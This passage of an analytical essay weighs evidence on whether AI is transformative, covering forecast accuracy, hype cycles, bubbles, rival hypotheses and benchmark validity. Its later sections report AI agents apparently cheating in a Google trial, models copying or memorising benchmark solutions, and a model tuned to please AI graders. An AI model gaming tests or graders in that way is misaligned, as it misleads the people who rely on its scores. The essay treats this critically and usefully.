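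The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but in every other field fewer than about half were. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because computers' falling costs and rising power were already a clear trend in 1967. Kay argued that someone in 1966 who expected materials, transport and medicine to keep advancing at their historic pace would have greatly overestimated their progress, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics.

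Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016), who was researching long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked this confidence against their shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener said they would accept bets on these at odds between five to one against and five to one on. Those odds correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 more than 83% likely. Muehlhauser conceded that the book also disclaims any attempt to predict the future.

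Military forecasters seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 to 1, giving partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, again did better (0.87) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65).

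The test was easy to pass, however. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, had put the system on sale or was using it even experimentally, so a weapon that no army ever bought in quantity could pass. Kott and Perconti dropped the forecasters' caveats, which made the test harder, but they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. Some forecasts were also cautious, such as the forecast that laser weapons would *not* be available on ground or air vehicles.

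Forecasts score much lower when the test includes timing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that by this rule about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when.

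Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study with the same rule. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel, and found that about 35% succeeded. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. Unlike the earlier study, it found no difference in success rates between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than 20.

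Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But Mullins could measure the error in a date only when the event had happened. Predictions of things that have never happened, which are the most overoptimistic of all, count as failures but are left out of this comparison. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic.

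The accuracy of long-range technology forecasts thus ranges from about one in seven to three in four, depending mostly on whether a forecast counts as correct once a prototype exists somewhere in the world or only if the predicted event happens near the right date. Neither standard requires the technology to change society. The closest evidence on social effects comes from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and a forecast of transformative AI is by definition a prediction about effects.

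Trends that predict computer power well can mislead forecasters who extend them to everything computers might do. The programmer Dan Luu graded the records of several well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil 7%. Luu blamed Kurzweil's assumption that exponential progress must continue, his generous reading of the facts, and his habit of seeing technology as a cure for everything.

Muehlhauser himself came to doubt that we can learn much from such studies. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he pointed out that many old forecasts are too vague to grade, few of the forecasters gave probabilities, and nobody recorded what a simple guess would have been at the time. A forecaster can get a high score just by choosing easy questions. The studies also sample published forecasts, so they don't show what share of heavily promoted technologies succeed.

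### Does hype follow a cycle?

Since 1995, Gartner has published the "hype cycle", a curve of expectations for a promoted technology over time. In this curve, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early buyers are disappointed, then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner says the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time". Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) thought it needed a systematic review because many investors rely on it.

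Gartner's hype cycle curve describes excitement followed by disappointment, which is common, but it also predicts a recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for this pattern in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, though not necessarily the curve.

Later counts suggest that most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle from excitement to disappointment to wide use. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts since 2000, which included about 200 technologies. He found that more than 50 appeared in only one year, and that only a handful, such as cloud computing, moved through the cycle roughly as expected. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that reach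 the disappointment stage never recover.

These counts depend on which technologies Gartner chose to list, and it could rename a technology or drop one because readers already knew about it. But the counts undermine a common defence of disappointing products, that every great technology goes through a trough. By *The Economist*'s figures, a product in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovery. Many successful technologies never had a trough, so promoters can't treat disappointment as a sign of success, and critics can't treat a lack of disappointment as proof of a bubble.

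### Which technologies should we compare AI with?

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event by starting with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which it happened. Those similar cases are called a reference class, and an event usually belongs to more than one. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he can't decide whether to go from either figure alone.

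AI's estimated chance of success also depends on which technologies it is compared with. It looks hopeless compared with nuclear fusion, which researchers have worked on since the 1950s without producing a commercial power plant, and almost certain to succeed compared with electricity. Earlier AI research falls in between, since researchers often reached their goals, but decades late and by other methods. If someone assigns these three classes success rates of 0%, 20% and 100% and weights them equally, AI gets a 40% chance, but adding another class, such as blockchain, would change that number.

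A class of technologies is useful for estimating how often promoted technologies fall short only if people could have defined it before they knew the results. Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies because they improve work in many industries. Technologies are included in that group because they succeeded, so its success rate is close to 100%. A list of notorious flops has the opposite problem, since it includes only failures.

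The comparison class should also share AI's causes of success and failure. Fusion is a poor match in one respect, since no power station sells fusion electricity, while people already pay for AI. It may be a better match for superintelligence, since there is no generally accepted demonstration that anyone can build it. AI software resembles the information technologies that scored well in the assessments by Albright and by Kott and Perconti, because companies can copy it cheaply and it improves along measurable trends. Household robots have more in common with the physical technologies that scored badly. AI that writes code and AI that cleans kitchens can therefore belong to different classes, and a single estimate of AI's chances hides the difference.

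### What a false alarm can show

The reference class problem is most severe when someone judges AI by a single past case. In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten discussed an argument he called the "coffeepocalypse", that rulers once feared coffee houses would cause social disorder, but coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with fears about coffee. People use the same reasoning about benefits when they argue that AI must be overhyped because the metaverse was.

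Alexander compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then noticed that he had liked a similar argument from his own side, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against being sure that superintelligence was impossible. Like one false alarm about coffee, one mistaken denial about atoms doesn't prove much about AI.

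Alexander considered ways to rescue such arguments. The example might show that confident people can be wrong, but that refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain. It might instead remind people of a general pattern, such as the many moral panics that came to nothing. For that to help, Alexander said, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He thought nobody had made such a count and that it might be impossible.

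His last possibility was that the example is one small piece of evidence among many. He compared it to saying that Russia has good tanks as part of a case that it will win its war with Ukraine. Such evidence helps only if the speaker didn't go looking for it. If there are a hundred aspects of war, Russia is bound to be better in at least one, so a partisan can always find an advantage to mention.

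Lists of failed or successful technologies reveal almost nothing about how often promoted technologies fail unless the writers explain how they chose the cases. If 900 of 1,000 promoted technologies failed, a critic could list 20 failures and an enthusiast could list 20 successes. Both could produce lists just as long if only 100 had failed. Such lists also miss technologies that failed quietly and those that worked so well that people forgot anyone had doubted them.

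Some of Alexander's readers defended a narrower rule, which is to distrust threats described by people who would gain from being believed. This rule at least relies on a feature of the case instead of a random precedent. It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an alarm was false. One reader pointed out that people now remember the Y2K computer bug and the hole in the ozone layer as false alarms, although programmers and governments had worked to prevent the damage. Another had expected serious trouble in 2000 at the many small firms that had done nothing about the bug, and was surprised at how little there was.

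The alarm over coffee may have been justified. Alexander noted that people did organise revolutions in coffee houses, as kings had feared. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 makes a similar case for other old warnings, arguing that machines did put textile workers out of work and that writing did weaken the habit of memorising poems. But algon33 concedes that these changes brought large benefits and that the predicted ruin was often exaggerated. Whether the old pessimists were right depends on how much of a prediction has to come true. The same question arose when Kott and Perconti gave half marks to weapons forecasts.

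### Combining a base rate with evidence

A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about a particular technology can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 heavily promoted technologies deliver what their promoters said. Suppose also that many customers soon buy the product and keep paying for it in 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, which is 16 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. Of the 24 technologies that customers adopt this way, 16 succeed, so seeing such adoption raises the chance of success from 20% to 67%.

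Only 4 of the 76 technologies without rapid paid adoption deliver, so the chance for a technology in this group is about 5%. The metaverse was in this group by the end of 2022. Once a product's adoption is known, quoting the 20% base rate ignores most of the evidence, whether a critic uses it to doubt a product with millions of paying customers or a promoter uses it to defend one nobody buys.

The result depends heavily on how often failures show the same sign. If 40% of them do, 32 failures and 16 successes show it, and the chance that a technology with the sign succeeds is only 33%. Cheap credit or artificially low prices could make the sign this common among failures. In the 1960s, American manufacturers lost large sums selling several nuclear plants at fixed prices, and those low prices helped persuade electricity companies to order many more. The companies eventually ordered about 250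 reactors and cancelled nearly half. Orders were therefore a poor sign that nuclear power would be cheap.

The definition of success matters as much as the numbers. Rapid paid adoption is good evidence that a product is useful, but video games and smartphones had it too, and few people would compare games with the industrial revolution. If only 2 in 100 promoted technologies transform society, and the rates of rapid paid adoption in each group are the same as before, seeing such adoption raises the chance that a technology will be transformative from 2% to about 14%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because many useful products that don't transform society would also be adopted rapidly by paying customers.

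### Bubbles

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that later changes the world. During Britain's railway mania of the mid-1840s, Parliament approved thousands of miles of line, and at its height the country was spending roughly 7% of national income on construction. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Over roughly the same period the network grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000, and it carried passengers and goods long after the shareholders had lost their money.

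The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that railway speculation in the 1830s ended well for investors. That success helped convince people in the 1840s that the sceptics would be wrong again. The technology was the same both times, but in the 1840s investors were paying for lines that would compete with one another for too few passengers.

Odlyzko also investigated a famous claim from the internet boom, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. He and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that by the late 1990s it was only about doubling each year. Telecoms companies had laid far more cable than they could use, and many went bankrupt. The Nasdaq share index, which was full of technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The internet still transformed commerce and communication.

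The economist Carlota Perez thinks this sequence is normal. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she described five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each beginning with speculators pouring money into new infrastructure. A crash follows, and then, if governments and firms adapt, the technology spreads through the whole economy over a longer period. Her theory explains how a bubble can leave something useful behind. But she studied revolutions that happened, so her work can't show how often a bubble leads to one. The theory fits railway lines, which can last for a century, better than computer chips, which companies replace within a few years.

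In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study business at the University of Maryland, compared 58 innovations and found that some, such as radio broadcasting and aviation, had produced bubbles while others, such as lasers and FM radio, had not. Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how a technology would make money, when investors could buy shares in companies that depended entirely on it, when many of those investors were inexperienced, and when a simple story made success seem inevitable. None of these conditions measures how important the technology will be. Goldfarb told *Wired* in 2025 that AI scored 8 out of 8 on his and Kirsch's scale for bubbles.

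A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence against transformative AI. Suppose a crash has a 70% chance if AI is going to transform society, because investors overpay for real revolutions too, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of transformation at 20% should then lower it to about 16%. The cause of the crash would matter more. The promise itself would be in doubt if shares fell because customers had stopped paying for AI or the models had stopped improving. But if too many companies had borrowed to build competing data centres, the use of AI might keep growing each year, as railway travel did after 1850.

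## What would distinguish a transformative technology from an ordinary one?

An observation helps us choose between two views of AI only if the views predict different things. AI's rising test scores can't settle whether it will spread slowly, like electricity, or multiply the world economy within a decade, because people on both sides expect scores to rise. To find evidence that could settle it, both sides need to state their views precisely enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

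### Four hypotheses

People who say that AI is mostly hype can accept that chatbots are useful for some things, but they expect AI to add little to firms' total output and customers to lose interest once they have to pay its full cost. Critics seldom put a number on this, but cautious economic forecasts suggest one. In the lowest scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI adds 1.25% to world output over ten years. That is about 0.12% a year, which would be very hard to detect against a long-run growth trend of 2.07% a year.

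In an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is "normal technology", meaning that we should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity and expect it to change most work, but over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered decades quite fast. Some readers have misunderstood the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they don't mean trivial or predictable.

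A third group expects change on the scale of the industrial revolution. That comparison leaves a lot to judgement, so *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) added more detailed criteria. AI would qualify as transformative if it could, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, in 2016. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that caused change on that scale, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons caused such change. The jobs criterion measures what AI can do rather than what firms use it for, so AI could meet it before the economy changed.

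Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered the definition imagined something much smaller than it describes. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

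Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce this confusion by dividing transformative change into three grades. In every grade the change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it would be a widespread rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would also radically change the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. By these grades, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity makes AI both normal and transformative, and they disagree with Karnofsky only about whether it will be radically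 transformative.

The boldest hypothesis is explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined as a world economy growing by 30% a year. At a growth rate g, the time an economy takes to double is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

which is 35 years at 2% and about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, the first economy would be 22% larger and the second nearly 14 times as large. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. Davidson calculates that at ten times today's pace, the same change would take seven years.

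To explain how AI might cause explosive growth, Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. The first billion raises output, a second billion helps less, and after ten billion another billion makes little difference because there aren't enough people to use them. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, the shortage of workers would disappear. The systems could also think of cheaper ways to make and run more systems, which would have more ideas in turn. For explosive growth to happen, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge science, starting businesses and running factories. If even one essential step still needed a person, that step could hold back the rest. In 2021 Davidson gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance this century.

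A technology can change the economy greatly without making it grow explosively. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a case in which AI adds at most nine times the existing effort to each task it automates. World output could then rise no more than about tenfold, even if AI automated every task. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, but only 4.7% if it took fifty. In the early decades of the industrial revolution, Britain's output per head grew by less than 1% a year, which is slow by modern standards. Some writers blur the distinction between the size of a change and its speed by including speed in their definitions. Ajeya Cotra, for example, used "transformative AI" for AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year.

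### From invention to changed institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan described four in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then learn to use the products, and finally firms, laws and habits change. Each stage needs its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods, trials comparing people who work with and without a product measure its usefulness, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure the wider effects.

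Delays can begin with researchers, who tend to crowd into the same approach and neglect others. Turning a method into a product takes longer still. Language models can pass the bar exam, but legal work differs from answering exam questions, and a product also has to be reliable. Prospect cites sepsis-prediction programs, which often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars, which kept meeting unusual situations.

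Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion because, once a good product exists, people still have to learn what to use it for, and in dangerous work they wait for evidence that it is safe. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. For example, a survey may find that most doctors use AI when many of them use it only to type up dictated notes.

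Organisations and laws are often the slowest to change. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. Many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Productivity in American factories rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Sometimes the change doesn't come at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

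Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, which it can do only as fast as people let it. He and Kapoor therefore doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, since a machine can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

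News about models can hardly refute the normal-technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because they expect slow effects even if abilities advance rapidly. They also say the thesis is as much a recommendation as a forecast, and a recommendation can't be false. But they do risk being wrong in predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they think good teams with simple software already get nearly everything they can from the available data, so extra computing power would help much less than it does in chess. A tournament between AI programs and such teams could test this.

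### Could AI speed up its own spread?

AI might help with every stage of its own adoption, whereas electricity couldn't redesign the factories that used it. AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and draft new procedures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly or that progress has strict speed limits. A factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy wires and motors, but most offices already have computers that can run AI services. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI could match electricity's effects in much less time because it can be integrated with existing information technology.

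The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more like an employee. A firm has to reorganise to make good use of a tool, but it already knows how to hire someone who can learn the job. If older firms refused to use AI this way, new ones staffed mostly by AI could take their customers.

Even so, the slowest stage limits how much AI could speed things up. Suppose a technology needs 5 years to become a good product, 5 for people to learn to use it, 10 for firms to reorganise and 10 for the law to catch up, or 30 years in total. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls only to 21 years. If it speeds up reorganisation by the same amount, the total falls to 12 years, 10 of which are for the law to catch up. Competition might push firms to move quickly, but it has less influence on a parliament, and designing a five-year medical trial faster does not shorten the trial itself.

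The two sides should therefore expect different delays between when AI first succeeds at a task and when people routinely use it for that task. A delay of only months in law or medicine would support *AI 2027*, because caution and regulation are strongest there. Rapid adoption in programming would be weaker evidence, since programmers can test the results themselves and rarely need anyone's permission.

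### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought both sides together to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

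Much of their agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which they use for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. For example, they expect automating one part of AI research to speed up research only moderately, because some other part will become a bottleneck. Both also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal.

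They all think AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website when asked. They expect that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI will be unable to discover new science independently. They all think AI will be at least as important as the internet.

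Both camps also say in the statement that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that companies should accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They want governments to employ people who can follow the technology and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

Because the two camps agree on so much, an uneventful economy in 2028 wouldn't show that either was right. If AI discovered new science by itself before 2029, both would have been wrong about that. They disagree about what comes later. When they wrote the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

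In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about extinction from AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, almost as far apart as at the start. The participants proposed many questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but they expected those answers to close only a small part of the gap.

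### Rival predictions

Interest rates might respond earlier than other economic measures because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that expecting transformative AI soon should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people expect it to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When fewer people save, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the standard theory,

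r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, γ is how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 30%, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

Uncertainty could have the opposite effect, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. A large rise in rates with no other explanation would therefore be stronger evidence that investors expect transformative AI than low rates would be that they don't. Rates would still only reflect investors' beliefs, which may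 be mistaken.

In the table below, entries without a named source are inferences from the hypotheses, because their supporters haven't stated a threshold.

| Evidence | Mostly hype | Normal technology | Industrial-revolution scale | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Success mainly on tasks close to published examples | Existing benchmarks may fall by 2027–28 (Asterisk) | AI can do the work behind most 2016 jobs or over half of wages (Karnofsky) | AI can replace people in most jobs, including frontier science (Davidson) |
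| Reliability | Too many errors for unsupervised work | Simple errands may still fail at the end of 2029 (Asterisk) | Works unaided at about the cost of a person (Karnofsky) | No essential step needs a person |
| Output at work | Little gain after counting time spent on checking | Gains on some tasks, with larger ones after firms reorganise | Large gains in most industries | The number of workers no longer limits output |
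| AI research speed | No lasting increase | Moderately faster, with people or experiments holding it back | No increase required | Each improvement speeds up the next |
| Productivity growth | About 0.1 points a year at most | A gradual rise over decades | A lasting break in the long-run trend, at no agreed yearly rate | World output grows by 30% a year (Davidson) |
| Real interest rates | No change because of AI | A small rise at most | A rise once people expect it soon, though theorists disagree | A much larger rise, with the same disagreement |

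The speed of AI research is the best indicator of whether AI will be a normal technology or cause explosive growth, and it should distinguish the two before growth changes. Early benchmark results are the least useful indicator. Productivity growth has a precise threshold only for the explosive case. Income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, so an increase of half a percentage point could be an early sign of something larger or the whole effect of a useful product.

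Transformative AI might also arrive without any warning in economic statistics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, expects growth to stay around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise thought that radical change might arrive without smaller changes first. Slow growth is therefore evidence against a gradual transformation, but it hardly counts against a sudden one.

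### What makes a test severe

Agreeing on what to measure isn't enough if the test is easy to pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Asking a model to write a well-known sorting program is a weak test of whether it can invent software, because it could succeed by copying. Asking for a working program that solves a new problem is a more severe test.

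Stating the test in advance also matters. If a model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests by luck, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that chose which result to publish after seeing them all could make a lucky pass look like success on a severe test. A critic who searched 20 tests for one failure could mislead people in the same way.

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google didn't say how many attempts the agents had needed or exactly what it counted as human help. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so Google's team added safeguards and tried again. Students often write small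 operating systems, and many are available online, but Google reported no check for copying. It also didn't release the prompt, the code or the agents' logs. The agents might have produced the system even if they couldn't write original software of that size.

Kapoor and his colleagues still took the experiment seriously as further evidence that agents can work for a long time without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more such trials, because long, realistic tasks are too expensive and varied for ordinary benchmarks. An outside group could make Google's trial a stricter test by choosing an unusual, unpublished design, fixing the budget and the permitted human help beforehand, and reporting every attempt.

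Whoever judges whether AI is transformative should have nothing to gain from the result, or should at least share the job with someone who wants the opposite result. This applies to critics as well as companies. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. But they are also writing a book defending their thesis, and the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario. The two camps said in a joint statement that they were working together on measures to distinguish between the futures they predict. Those measures would be more convincing if both camps fixed the thresholds before seeing the data and let someone else score the results.

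## What do test results and new discoveries show?

Companies announce new AI models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. By late 2026, the best models had scored at or near full marks on several benchmarks that experts had designed to be very hard. A high score may reflect ability, but also answers the model saw in training, faulty tasks, or the software that connects the model to the test. Even a sound score can mislead when a test measures something narrower than its name suggests, a problem psychologists call weak construct validity. For example, a teacher can mark a spelling test perfectly and still learn little about how well a child writes.

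### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

From 2024 until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the usual test of whether AI could repair software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and it passes if they show that the bug is gone and everything else still works.

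OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned this version of the benchmark, which it had created. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details the task description had not mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name absent from the bug report, so it failed any correct repair that used a different name. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

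The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set (0.594 × 138 / 500), so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, partly because the models were running out of fair tasks to solve, and this could have been mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

Some models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added six points to its score. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three reproduced details of the original fixes, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification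 number to do so. These findings don't show how much the models' prior exposure raised their scores.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its advice. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks couldn't be solved as written.

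If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so loose that an incomplete repair would pass. The model may have passed others by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

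Faulty tasks can't explain the rise, because they were just as faulty when the best score was 23.3%. Copying and memorisation could explain part of it, since newer models may have seen more of the answers or become better at finding them. The 57-point rise is therefore good evidence that models improved at programming, but it is not a reliable measure of how much they improved.

### What a passing score measures

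Passing hidden tests is a narrower ability than doing software engineering, even when the tests are fair. As described earlier, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons.

Most benchmarks have a similar limit because computers can only mark tasks with a clear right answer. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for clear-cut problems and leaves out the messiness of real work. Companies also train models on tasks a computer can mark, so the models get the most practice at the kind of work the benchmarks contain.

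GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may show that a model can score higher on benchmarks while becoming less pleasant to work with. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. His evidence is a collection of users' reactions, most of them negative, and annoyed users may be more likely to post.

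Scores also can't easily show how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, argues that benchmarks can rank models but don't measure the distance between them. A rise from 0% to 1% on "make scientific breakthroughs" might transform the world, while a rise from 80% to 90% might matter much less. So a steep line on a chart of scores doesn't by itself show that AI is advancing faster than before.

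### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then win. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed the test to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and kept some of the games private so that models couldn't train on them.

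On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, it had two very different scores on these private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

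| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

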